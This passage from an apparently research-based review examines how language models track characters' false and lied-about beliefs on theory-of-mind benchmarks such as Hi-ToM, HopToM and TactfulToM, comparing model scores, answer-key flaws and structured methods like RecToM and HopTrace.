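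Early mistakes about a lie may carry forward into a model's final answer, but this explanation is untested. Researchers could test it by letting a model reason before it answers, stopping it partway through, correcting or inserting a mistake about a lie, and then letting it continue. If the change usually altered the final answer, that would show that early mistakes carry forward.

Chain-of-thought prompting has since helped newer models more. In Gong and colleagues' tests, it raised accuracy on Hi-ToM from 66.5% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-V3, and from 52.5% to 64.7% for Qwen3-32B with its built-in reasoning turned off. These scores combine stories with and without lies, so the prompting could still have lowered accuracy on the stories with lies. The conflicting official answers probably affect this comparison too. Each model's overall score is exactly the average of its plain and chain-of-thought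 scores, which suggests that Gong and colleagues used Hi-ToM's two copies of each question.

Gong and colleagues also conclude that very long reasoning leads models to wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes on Hi-ToM were concentrated in responses of around 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and OpenAI's o3 did worse with more reasoning effort. But they limited most responses to 2,048 tokens, which is roughly 8,000 characters of English, so many of the long responses may have been cut off before reaching an answer. When they stopped the reasoning of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. That could mean that further reasoning was harmful, or that the model had often been failing to reach an answer within the limit.

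The list of answer choices may also cause errors. Without it, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 54.9% to 69.1%. Gong and colleagues describe responses in which a model goes back and forth through the choices looking for a reason to pick one, instead of following the story. A lie could supply such a reason, because it names one of the containers on the list, but they didn't test this. The gain could also come from shorter responses, which would be less likely to hit the length limit.

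### How a model looks up a belief

A model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so some researchers have studied its internal workings. A language model stores a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token of the text and updates it in a series of layers. Attention heads in these layers bring in information from earlier tokens. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two texts, copy a vector from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes.

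In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used this method on simple stories. In one, Bob fills a container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. They found a pattern they call a lookback, in which the model stores one copy of a label with some information and sends another copy to the place where it will need that information. The model then retrieves the information by matching the two copies, much as a cloakroom attendant finds a coat by matching the two halves of a ticket.

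To answer a question about Carla's container, the model uses two lookbacks:

1. It has labeled each character, container and drink as first or second in the story. It matches the labels for Carla and her container and finds that they go with the second drink.
2. It uses the label "second drink" to find the word "coffee".

The best evidence for these steps comes from an experiment on Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers ran the model on another story, where tea was the first drink and the correct answer. When they copied a vector from a middle layer of that run into the run on the original story, the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer". Beer was the wrong answer to both questions, but it was the first drink in the original story. The vector must have carried the label "first drink" and not the word "tea". When they copied a vector from a later layer, the answer changed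 to "tea" in all 80 cases.

When the story states that Bob can see what Carla does, the model uses a third lookback to add her actions to what Bob knows.

Nobody lies in these stories. Prakash and colleagues also analyzed only questions that the models answered correctly, so their results describe how belief tracking works when it succeeds. The results still suggest how a lie might cause an error. The sentence "Aiden publicly claimed that the pear is in the blue drawer" mentions Aiden, the pear and the drawer. A model that linked those three would wrongly answer that Aiden thinks the pear is in the drawer. It should instead link the drawer to Emma, Charlotte and Benjamin, whom the sentence doesn't mention.

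Further evidence comes from *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026), a study of false beliefs and false photographs. It found that some attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct detect that a belief differs from the world, and other heads in later layers then retrieve the answer. When the researchers removed the false-belief signal just before those later layers, the retrieval heads attended more to the object's current location than to its old one. Adding the signal to a true-belief story had the opposite effect.

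In these experiments, the signal switches between an object's old location and its current one, but a lie can require a third location. Charlotte last saw the pear in the suitcase, and it is now in the chest, but the correct answer is the drawer, where the lie puts it. The model would have to replace the suitcase with the drawer in its record of what Charlotte believes before it could retrieve the right answer. Sahin and colleagues didn't test this, but they suggest future work on a similar case, in which someone sees an object move and is later told that it never did.

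### Answers from the wrong passage

You et al. examined the wrong answers Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B gave on HopToM, where each layer of belief in the main questions depends on a different event. Among the wrong answers to fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's and 50% of Qwen3's would have been right if the question had stopped at an earlier name. On second-order questions, most wrong answers gave the last-named character's own belief, much as GPT-4 often did on Hi-ToM.

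Chance could partly explain the fourth-order figures. A fourth-order question contains three shorter questions, each with its own answer. If a story mentions six wrong places for the object, a random wrong answer would match one of those three answers up to half the time. Qwen3's 50% could therefore be mostly chance, but Gemma's 75% is harder to explain that way.

You et al. then checked which part of the story each answer came from. They blocked the model's attention from the question and answer to one paragraph at a time and measured how much less likely its original answer became. For correct answers, hiding the paragraph that settles the full question made the answer about 18 million times less likely for Gemma and 180,000 times less likely for Qwen3. Hiding a paragraph that settles only a shorter question had little effect.

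The pattern reversed for wrong answers that matched the answer to a shorter question. Hiding the paragraph that settles the shorter question had the largest effect in 81% of Gemma's cases and 90% of Qwen3's. Hiding the paragraph that settles the full question made almost no difference, so the models had barely used it.

Part of this result is expected, since a model that answers "suitcase" probably depends on the paragraph that mentions the suitcase. The experiment shows that the model relied on the wrong passage, but not why. It may have stopped partway through the chain of names, or picked a prominent passage that happened to match a shorter question.

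You et al. also used activation patching on pairs of third-order questions that differ in one name. Information about that name mostly went directly to the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer, rather than through the other names. This suggests that the models don't work along the chain by passing a partial answer from each name to the next. You et al. caution that the models may still represent some of the intermediate beliefs.

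Of these three studies of models' internal workings, only the one by You and colleagues includes lies, and they don't report the errors in those stories separately. The results therefore don't rule out that models make the same mistakes just as often when everyone is honest. Hiding parts of the pear story from a model would test more directly how it uses a lie. Its answer about Charlotte should depend on the line with Aiden's claim, and its answer about Isabella on the line in which she moves the pear.

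## Do the models of 2025 and 2026 still lose accuracy?

He and colleagues measured accuracy on stories with zero to four lies, and nobody appears to have repeated this measurement on a model newer than GPT-4. At least five later studies, including *Decompose-ToM*, tested newer models on Hi-ToM, but none reports separate scores for stories with and without lies. It is therefore unknown whether current models still lose accuracy when characters lie, although their overall scores limit how large the loss can be.

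### Recent scores on Hi-ToM

Accuracy improved slowly at first. GPT-4 scored 58% to 60% in 2023, and its successor GPT-4o scored 60.7% when Gong and colleagues tested it. Small open models still get most of the questions wrong. Three of them scored between 32.6% and 41.4% in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*.

The larger models of 2026 do better. In June, Lei and colleagues published results for four models on 400 Hi-ToM questions, and in October, You and colleagues published results for four models on all 600. Both teams used chain-of-thought prompting:

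| Model | Developer | June, 400 questions (%) | October, 600 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 92.25 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | 90.5 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 77.75 | – |
| Gemma 4 26B | Google | 76.0 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | – | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | – | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | – | 62.5 |

GPT-6 Sol's overall score of 80.3% is weak evidence of how lies affect its accuracy. If all its mistakes were in the 45 stories with claims, it would have scored about 47% on those and 100% on the rest. If its mistakes were spread evenly, it would have scored the same on both groups. The largest possible gap is smaller for models with higher overall scores. Gemini 3 Flash missed 7.75% of the June questions, so lies could have lowered its accuracy on stories with claims by at most about 21 points, assuming that the 400 questions include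 the usual share of such stories.

The June results by order are more informative:

| Model | Zeroth (%) | First (%) | Second (%) | Third (%) | Fourth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 85.0 | 83.75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100 | 95.0 | 88.75 | 83.75 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 88.75 | 60.0 | 68.75 | 71.25 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 100 | 93.75 | 65.0 | 62.5 | 58.75 |

All four models identified the object's real location correctly every time, even when characters lied. Gemini 3 Flash also answered all 80 first-order questions correctly, so lies did not reduce its accuracy on them. In 2023, by contrast, GPT-4's joint accuracy at this order fell by 32 points.

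Lei and colleagues don't say how many of the 80 questions come from stories with lies, but some must, because the researchers blame communication between characters for the errors of two rival methods. Few or none may come from stories with four lies, which are rare in Hi-ToM. The other three models each made between four and nine first-order mistakes. Those mistakes could all be in the stories with the most lies, so these models' accuracy could still fall steeply as the number of lies rises.

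GPT-5.4 did worse on second-order questions than on fourth-order ones, even though fourth-order questions seem harder. The model may be taking shortcuts. In Hi-ToM, the correct answer matches a simpler one more often at fourth order than at second, so a model that stops reasoning early can do better on fourth-order questions.

### Why one model scored 92% and 71%

Gemini 3 Flash's scores on the two tests differ by almost 22 points. Random variation can't explain a gap that large, since the standard error of the difference is only about 2 points if the answers are independent. The mix of question orders can't explain it either, because each order makes up a fifth of the questions in both studies.

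The answer key probably accounts for some of the difference. You et al. scored answers against the released key. If they used both copies of each question, the key's conflicting answers cap a consistent model's score at 88.5%. A model that would get 92.25% with a perfect key would then get about 82%, and that drop of about 10 points is roughly half of the difference.

Lei and colleagues' answer key seems to have fewer errors, because two models matched all 400 of its answers once the team added its method, RecToM. The team doesn't explain how it chose the 400 questions, which may also be easier than the rest.

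The amount of reasoning probably matters too. Lei and colleagues ran Gemini at its default reasoning effort, which is high. In their main tests, You and colleagues did not request extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it answers.

Different reasoning defaults also make it hard to compare models within the June study. GPT-5.4 defaults to medium effort and used about 600 tokens per question, while Gemini used about 1,100. If these totals include the prompt, which averages about 450 tokens, GPT-5.4 wrote about 150 tokens per question and Gemini about 650. Gemini's 14.5-point lead could therefore come partly from longer reasoning, and neither study can show which model follows beliefs better.

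### Do models trained to reason do better?

Some newer models learn through reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before they answer. In early 2026, Gong and colleagues compared such models with ordinary ones from the same developers. Qwen3 can work in either mode, so they tested it with its reasoning on and off:

| Model | Built-in reasoning | All orders (%) | First order (%) | Fourth order (%) |
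|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 60.7 | 69.2 | 38.3 |
| o4-mini | yes | 54.7 | 73.1 | 24.9 |
| o3 | yes | 74.7 | 91.2 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 69.4 | 65.0 | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 54.9 | 76.2 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 55.8 | 66.7 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 48.1 | 67.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 58.6 | 62.9 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 68.0 | 77.5 | 44.6 |

Reasoning models scored 1 to 22 points higher than their non-reasoning counterparts on first-order questions in every comparison. On fourth-order questions, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B did much worse than their non-reasoning counterparts.

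Gong and colleagues attribute these results to long reasoning. They report that o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. But their limit of 2,048 tokens per response could explain both findings, because a model is more likely to run out of tokens before it answers when the question is harder or the effort setting is higher.

The paper's analysis of the models' faulty reasoning found a kind of mistake that comes directly from lies. A model reads a character's claim about where an object is, then treats the claim as a fact that everyone now knows. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, or whether it happened on Hi-ToM or on one of the two other benchmarks tested. Its description of the mistake also doesn't quite fit Hi-ToM, because it says that a claim changes nothing without corroboration, while under the exit-order rule a claim alone can change what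 a listener believes.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn made a more controlled comparison in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) by running Anthropic's Claude with its reasoning on and off. They wrote new versions of the small changes that Ullman used in 2023 to make GPT-3.5 fail. Claude averaged 71% across the 14 questions with reasoning and 50% without.

In one of these stories, Jake himself fills a shoebox with toys and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself. De Haan and colleagues take such cases to mean that reasoning helps a model find a solution it could already reach, rather than giving it a new way of understanding minds.

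Reasoning didn't help with every change. In another story, a flower is on top of a chest, and someone moves it to a suitcase while its owner is out. The owner should be able to see that it has moved when they return, but Claude answered that the owner would look on the chest and called the story "a classic false belief task". All the models scored zero on both versions of that story.

The same study used Strange Stories, a set of short stories that Francesca Happé published in 1994 to test whether people understand why characters say things that aren't literally true. Claude (with and without reasoning), DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and Grok 3 mini got full marks on the stories about lies and white lies. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 did worse on the double bluff, in which someone tells the truth or makes the obvious choice because they expect an opponent to assume the opposite. Claude scored 83% on it with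 reasoning and 67% without.

These samples have only a few stories of each kind, and the models may have seen the published ones in training. None of the stories has a long chain of nested beliefs. The results show that recent models can recognize and explain a lie, which GPT-4 could already do in short stories in 2023.

### A harder test

Many Hi-ToM questions have shortcuts, so You and colleagues built HopToM to remove them. They first decided what happens, who learns of each event, and who knows that the others learned of it. They then chose questions in which each layer of belief depends on a different event, and wrote the story last.

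They made ten basic plots this way, with ten variations of each that change the names, settings and objects. Each variation appears once as prose and once as a dialogue, which makes 200 texts. Each text has five main questions, from first to fifth order, and four control questions that a reader can answer with fewer steps or by a shortcut. The standard version has no answer choices.

These are the scores on the main questions when the models answered directly, without being asked to reason first. The last row is from a small pilot study with people:

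| | First (%) | Second (%) | Third (%) | Fourth (%) | Fifth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average of the four models | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| People | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

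The small rise at fifth order for two of the models may come from another shortcut. In the main questions, each further layer of belief depends on an earlier event, so the answer to a fifth-order question is usually one of the first places in the story. A model that names an early place will sometimes be right.

Reasoning greatly improved accuracy on fourth-order questions, but the models still got many wrong. They averaged 20.0% with direct answers, 39.3% with chain-of-thought prompting on the prose stories, and 60.5% with extended thinking. Gong and colleagues found the opposite on Hi-ToM, and this result makes their token limit a more likely explanation. However, these models are newer than the ones they tested and may reason more efficiently.

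The human scores are not a reliable measure of what people can do. The twenty participants, from an online survey panel in China, answered 27 questions in about 24 minutes without being able to reread the three stories, whereas a model has the whole text available throughout. They got 42% of the first-order questions wrong. These questions are only about what one character believes, so forgetting is a more likely cause than an inability to understand beliefs. The stories also cover only three of the ten plots, so one confusing plot could change the results considerably. That may be why people did almost twice as well on third-order questions as on second-order ones.

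The answer format also affects accuracy. In a multiple-choice version of the prose stories, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy on main and control questions together rose from 34.0% to 92.4%. Gemini 3 Flash gained 9.8 points, GPT-6 Sol gained 2.9, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 6.2. The wrong choices were other places that the story mentions for the same object, so Opus couldn't have succeeded just by picking the only place mentioned in the story. It may have ruled out wrong answers one at a time, or it may have been able to work out many of the beliefs it got wrong when answering freely. Either way, its low scores in the table greatly understate how well it can do when choosing from a list, as in Hi-ToM.

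HopToM doesn't show how much lies contribute to any of these errors. Its appendix defines ten types of situation, including deceptive communication, secret observation and late arrival, but doesn't give the accuracy for any of them.

Even with those scores, the comparison would be weak. The ten variations of a plot all have the same structure, so comparing plots with and without deception would mean comparing only a handful of stories. Other differences between the plots could easily account for the result.

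The first-order scores suggest that lies cause few errors on simple questions when a model reasons first. With chain-of-thought prompting, Gemini 3 Flash missed two of 100 first-order questions about the prose stories, GPT-6 Sol missed six and Claude Opus 5.5 missed seven. DeepSeek-V4-Pro missed 24, however, and lies could have caused some of those errors.

### White lies

The Hi-ToM prompt includes a warning that characters lie, and each claim has a fixed form. In ordinary conversation, a reader has to notice the lie without a warning. Liu, Pretty and colleagues (2025), in *TactfulToM*, tested this with 100 conversations in which someone tells a white lie to spare another person's feelings.

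In one conversation, four friends are planning a cooking night. While Pearl is away, Jamey tells Marithza that upscale restaurants are expensive and less pleasant than casual ones. Pearl comes back and suggests trying a new Italian restaurant at the weekend. Jamey declines, claiming to have work. Marithza can guess the real reason from Jamey's earlier remark, which Pearl didn't hear.

The questions ask whether Jamey's statement was true, why Jamey said it, what the characters believe about one another, and who could tell that it was a lie. People scored above 85% on every type of question, but only twelve took part, and they covered only 15 of the 100 conversations. The best models were right less than half the time when they had to both recognize the lie and identify its motive.

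The models relied heavily on contradictions in the text to detect lies. When another part of the conversation directly contradicted the lie, DeepSeek-V3 recognized it as false in 79% of cases. Its rate fell to 52% when the conversation only hinted at the truth, and to 35% when it gave the motive for the lie but not the truth. GPT-4o's rate fell less, from 79% to 61%. In Hi-ToM, by contrast, the narrator reports every move of the object, so a model can always check a claim against the facts.

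Tracking who could detect the lie was even harder. GPT-4o correctly answered 69% to 74% of the questions about second-order beliefs, but only 4% to 9% of those that asked it to list everyone who knew whether the statement was true. Liu and colleagues conclude that models can follow beliefs but fail to apply them. The question formats may explain much of the gap, though, because the belief questions are multiple-choice, while a list is wrong if it has even one missing or extra name.

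Reasoning models had mixed results here too. DeepSeek's reasoning model beat its non-reasoning model on most types of question, but OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o.

DeepSeek-R1 got full marks on the white lies in the Strange Stories, but no model, including DeepSeek-R1, reached 50% on the combined measure in *TactfulToM*. The Strange Stories are short and well known, whereas the *TactfulToM* conversations are new to the models and average more than 32 turns, with characters joining and leaving. Unlike Hi-ToM, *TactfulToM* has no matching conversations without a lie, so the low scores can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the lie.

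## Which methods restore accuracy?

To answer a question about the pear story, a model has to work out what each character saw or heard, decide whether each listener believes Aiden's claim, and, for nested questions, combine the results. Several methods do part of this work for the model.

### Filtering the story

SimToM, the method tested in *Think Twice*, prompts the model twice, first to pick out the events that a character knows about and then to answer from that shorter story. If the question is where Charlotte thinks the pear is, the shorter story should include Emma moving the pear to the suitcase and Aiden's public claim. It should leave out Aiden moving the pear to the crate, so that the crate is no longer a tempting wrong answer.

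The model still has to infer whether Charlotte trusts Aiden, and a strict filter could make this harder. Charlotte left before Aiden, so a filter that keeps only what she saw would remove the line about his exit. The model needs that line to apply the exit-order rule.

TimeToM adds a timeline. The model numbers the lines of the story, lists what each character believes at each point, and finds the periods that the characters in the question share. It then treats a nested question as a first-order question about those periods. Lei and colleagues point out that neither method builds one character's beliefs inside another character's view of the story.

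*Decompose-ToM* filters the story once for each character in the question. For example, to answer "Where does Aiden think Charlotte thinks the pear is?", the model first goes through the story line by line and keeps only what Aiden knows. It then shortens the question to "Where does Charlotte think the pear is?" and filters Aiden's version of the story for what Charlotte knows. The remaining question is "Where is the pear?", which the model answers in the role of Charlotte.

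Both filters keep the public claim because the instructions state that everyone knows about public claims. The line about Aiden's exit also stays because the instructions state that a character knows when others leave a room. The final prompt repeats the exit-order rule, and the model should conclude that Charlotte believes Aiden.

This greatly improved GPT-4o's accuracy on nested questions:

| Order | Chain-of-thought (%) | SimToM (%) | Decompose-ToM (%) |
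|---|---|---|---|
| First | 74.2 | 75.0 | 76.7 |
| Second | 53.3 | 55.0 | 86.7 |
| Third | 45.0 | 48.3 | 87.5 |
| Fourth | 42.5 | 43.3 | 83.3 |

First-order accuracy barely changed. These questions need only one round of filtering, so filtering saves the model less work, and the model must still make the decision about trust. The final prompt's statement that communication doesn't "change the results of prior events that have been observed" may also cause mistakes, since it could lead a model to answer that Charlotte still believes in the suitcase. The researchers suggest instead that accuracy barely changed because a story filtered only once is still long and full of distracting lines. Their averages can't show which explanation is right.

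The method depends on a capable model. Llama-3-70B's fourth-order accuracy rose from 39.2% with chain-of-thought prompting to 87.5% with the method, but Gemini 1.5 Flash scored only about 5 points higher than with SimToM. If a model wrongly removes a line in the first round, it works from an incomplete story in every later round.

The method also requires many model calls. The model judges each remaining line separately in each round, so a fourth-order question about a 26-line story can take up to about 100 judgments. Keeping a list of who is in which room takes further calls.

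The researchers added lines to the stories stating which room each container is in, which could account for part of the gain. They don't specify whether they also included these lines when testing the other methods.

### One view inside another

RecToM, the method of Lei and colleagues, keeps a full record of what a character believes after each event. The model first lists the story's events and separates those that change the facts of the world, such as a move or an exit, from claims, which may change only what someone believes.

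The method then builds a view of the story for the first character in the question. While that character is in the room, the view matches the facts. After the character leaves, the view keeps the last known location until the character learns something new. The method builds the second character's view from the first character's view instead of from the original story, and builds each later view from the one before it. The last entry in the final view is the answer.

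Here are the views for the question of where Isabella thinks Charlotte thinks the pear is, leaving out the irrelevant lines:

| Event | Real location | Isabella's view | Charlotte's view within Isabella's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pear starts in the red chest | red chest | red chest | red chest |
| Emma moves it and leaves | blue suitcase | blue suitcase | blue suitcase |
| Charlotte and then Benjamin leave | blue suitcase | blue suitcase | blue suitcase |
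| Aiden moves it and leaves | blue crate | blue crate | blue suitcase |
| Isabella moves it and leaves | red chest | red chest | blue suitcase |
| Aiden claims it is in the blue drawer | red chest | red chest | blue drawer |

The lie appears in the last row. It doesn't change the pear's real location or what Isabella believes, since she left after Aiden. But Isabella heard the claim, so the method keeps it in her list of events and can use it to build Charlotte's view. If the method dropped every claim that Isabella disbelieves, it would wrongly answer "blue suitcase".

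When a listener accepts a claim, RecToM replaces the old location in the listener's beliefs with the new one, so the listener never believes both. This is the kind of belief revision that van Ditmarsch describes. Lei and colleagues also prove that beliefs in their method follow four standard rules of logic, including that nobody believes both a statement and its opposite. The proof doesn't cover whether the right people believe a claim.

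Whether a character believes a claim depends on rules that come with the task. The printed prompt for updating beliefs omits the exit-order rule and only tells the model to revise a character's beliefs whenever the character hears a claim about an object's location. With this prompt alone, Isabella would believe Aiden, and Aiden would believe his own lie. Lei and colleagues say they shortened the printed prompts and included the full ones in their released code. The full version presumably contains the rule, since RecToM answered every first-order question correctly with all four models.

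Keeping an explicit list of facts mattered more than having a program update it. Accuracy on Hi-ToM fell by at most 1.5 points when the model updated the list itself, but by 4 to 11 points without the list.

RecToM used about 6,600 tokens per Hi-ToM question with GPT-5.4, compared with 600 for chain-of-thought prompting. SimToM used 2,300 and gained about half as much accuracy as RecToM.

### Records and a program

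In HopTrace, from You and colleagues, the model reads the story once and writes a record of each event that changes someone's beliefs about the object. A program then answers every question from these records, without using the model again.

Each record contains a location, who has access to that information, and whose own belief changes. For the pear story, a simple set of records would be:

| Record | Location | Who has access | Whose own belief changes |
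|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red chest | all five | all five |
| 2 | blue suitcase | all five | all five |
| 3 | blue crate | Aiden, Isabella | Aiden, Isabella |
| 4 | red chest | Isabella | Isabella |
| 5 | blue drawer | all five | Emma, Charlotte, Benjamin |

The fifth record is Aiden's claim. To find where Isabella thinks Charlotte thinks the pear is, the program makes two searches, each starting from the latest record:

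1. It looks for the last record that changed Isabella's own belief and finds record 4.
2. It looks for the last record that Isabella knows Charlotte has access to and finds record 5, so the answer is the blue drawer.

The second search has to start from the end again, because if it continued backward from record 4, it would miss the lie and end at record 2, the suitcase. In tests on HopToM, a version that continued backward scored 39.9 points lower than the full method.

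With these simple records, though, the program would get another question wrong. Isabella and Aiden both have access to the claim, so the program would answer that Isabella thinks Aiden thinks the pear is in the drawer. The correct answer is still the crate, where she saw him put it. The model therefore has to distinguish between hearing a claim and believing it when it writes the records, for example by adding a record that keeps Aiden's belief at the crate. You et al. don't explain how the model learns the exit-order rule, but it may get it from the note that comes with each Hi-ToM story.

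Most of HopTrace's errors seem to come from the records the model writes. On a set of 90 HopToM questions, HopTrace's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 100% when the researchers replaced these records with correct ones. Qwen3-32B's records often left out who had watched whom, and its accuracy across HopToM rose only from 25.3% to 38.7%. Gemma 4 31B wrote better records and improved from 33.2% to 67.7%.

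HopTrace helped most with long chains of belief. On the main HopToM questions in prose, four larger models averaged 70.3% at fourth order with HopTrace and 48.3% with TimeToM, the best of the other methods. At second order, they averaged 67.0% with HopTrace and 67.5% with TimeToM.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that belief tracking improves with the structure of a model's reasoning, not its quantity. HopTrace's results suggest that both help. On HopToM's fourth-order questions, extended thinking alone tripled the models' accuracy to 60.5%, and adding HopTrace raised it to 83.2%.

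HopTrace also requires much less computation than the other structured methods. It used one call and about 4,200 tokens to answer nine questions about a HopToM story, while RecToM used 32 calls and about 165,000 tokens to answer five.

### Why do the results conflict?

Lei and colleagues report that RecToM scored 98.5% to 100% on 400 Hi-ToM questions. When You and colleagues ran it on all 600 questions, it scored 61.3% to 79.8%, while HopTrace scored 81.9% to 87.6%. This table gives each method's gain or loss compared with chain-of-thought prompting on the same questions:

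| Model | Test | SimToM (points) | TimeToM (points) | RecToM (points) | HopTrace (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | June | +12.0 | +12.5 | +22.3 | – |
| Gemma 4 26B | June | +7.8 | −5.8 | +23.5 | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | June | +0.3 | −5.3 | +9.5 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | June | −1.0 | −4.5 | +6.3 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | October | – | −25.0 | −3.1 | +17.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | October | – | +3.3 | −1.2 | +25.1 |
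| GPT-6 Sol | October | – | −1.8 | −1.1 | +2.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | – | +0.2 | 0.0 | +2.1 |

RecToM improved accuracy for every model tested in June but for none tested in October. Differences between the models can't be the only reason, because both teams tested Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 98.5% with RecToM in June and 67.5% in October.

An easier selection of questions in June can't fully explain this 31-point drop. Gemini got 394 of the 400 questions right in June and about 405 of the 600 right in October. Had it again got 394 of the original 400 right, it would have got only about 11 of the other 200 right. But 40 of those 200 are zeroth-order questions, which models almost never miss.

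Faults in the answer key probably explain about a third of the drop. If conflicts in the key capped scores at 88.5%, a method that would score 98.5% with a correct key would get about 87%. That leaves about 20 points of the drop unexplained.

Lei and colleagues seem to have had a better answer key. The two copies agree on only 72 third-order and 65 fourth-order questions. If the team tested 80 different questions at each of these orders, at least 23 must have conflicting official answers, yet RecToM matched the key on all of them with two models. Llama-3-70B's 87.5% with Decompose-ToM also exceeds 77.1%, the most a consistent method could get at fourth order if scored against both copies.

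Both results would make sense if one copy of the key is mostly right and the other contains most of the errors. The sample question in *Decompose-ToM* has the plain prompt, so the plain copy may be the better one. Researchers could check this by scoring the same responses against each copy. (Lei and colleagues may instead have corrected the answers or left out faulty questions, but they don't mention doing so.)

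Much of the remaining drop may come from how You and colleagues adapted RecToM. They cite an appendix for their changes to the prompts, but it gives only running times, so it is unclear whether their version included the exit-order rule. Someone who rebuilt the method from the printed prompts could easily have left the rule out.

If the pear story is typical, this omission would lower overall accuracy by about 12 points. In that story, a version in which everyone believes every claim gives wrong answers about Aiden and Isabella, who account for about 40% of the belief questions. Claims appear in 45 of the 120 stories (37.5%), and four in five questions are about beliefs, so the estimated drop is 0.4 × 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.12.

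The other methods' scores also suggest that adaptation mattered. With chain-of-thought prompting, which needs almost no adapting, Gemini's score fell by about 22 points between the two tests. It fell by 31 points with RecToM and by 42 with TimeToM, which both need several custom prompts.

The lack of extended thinking in October is a less likely cause of RecToM's drop, because Gemini at its lowest reasoning setting still scored 97.25% with RecToM in June.

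The most likely explanation is a faulty answer key combined with a weaker version of RecToM. Each team also found its own method best, and no independent team has compared the two. Running Lei and colleagues' released code on all 600 questions would be a good start.

HopTrace scored 87.6% with both Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, close to the highest possible score. It scored only about 82% with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and both models did better without it. You et al. don't explain why the results differ between models.

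### Answered examples and test-time training

Small models can improve a lot when they are first given similar questions with answers. In October 2026, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* compared two ways of using up to four of these examples. The first was to put them in the prompt. The second was test-time training, in which the researchers train a small set of added weights on the examples for three steps, ask the new question, and then reset the weights.

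| Model | No help (%) | Examples from other stories (%) | Examples from the same story (%) | Test-time training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.4 | 42.5 | 60.3 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7 | 48.2 | 60.6 | 40.7 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 32.6 | 29.3 | 39.5 | 47.3 |

Llama's accuracy rose by 19 points with examples from the same story but by only 1 point with examples from other stories, so the model probably didn't learn a general way to track beliefs. The same-story examples may have revealed part of the answer. In the pear story, if an example states that Charlotte thinks the pear is in the blue drawer, the model can repeat "blue drawer" when asked where Aiden thinks Charlotte thinks it is.

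The 1,200 test items include both copies of every question. The researchers excluded each test question from its own examples, but they don't say whether its other copy could appear among them.

Test-time training also used questions about the same story, so its gains have the same problem. Training the models on the story's text without answers didn't improve accuracy. In real use, nobody would have correct answers about the conversation a model is given.

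SimToM changed these small models' accuracy by less than 2 points. But the version tested limited the model's notes to 192 tokens and left the whole story in the second prompt, so it didn't really filter the story.

### Do these methods help with lies?

None of these studies scores the stories with lies separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from handling lies better. Two models had perfect scores with RecToM, so they made no mistakes about lies in the 400 selected questions, but these scores don't show how many such mistakes the models made without RecToM.

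Some of RecToM's improvement is not specific to deception. Lei and colleagues also tested it on FanToM, a set of conversations in which people miss information because they leave or join late, and it raised accuracy by 8 to 17 points over chain-of-thought prompting.

Other evidence suggests that a method does need a good way to handle claims. Lei and colleagues attribute the errors of two methods mainly to communication: SymbolicToM, which keeps a graph of everyone's beliefs, and AutoToM, which estimates beliefs from probabilities. Both did worse on Hi-ToM than chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-5.4 scored 77.75% with chain-of-thought prompting, 73.75% with AutoToM and 69.75% with SymbolicToM. SimToM and TimeToM also lowered first-order accuracy for three of the four models. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 91.25% with SimToM and to 78.75% with TimeToM. First-order questions have no nested beliefs,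 so mishandled claims are a plausible cause.

The successful methods don't detect lies, though. In Hi-ToM, fixed phrases mark every claim, and the exit-order rule determines who believes it. If Isabella truthfully announced that the pear was in the red chest, RecToM would update the other characters' beliefs just as it does for a lie. Its high scores show that a model can track many beliefs once it has a rule for whom to trust. The tests of RecToM and HopTrace didn't include a version without that rule, so they don't show how much either method depends on it.

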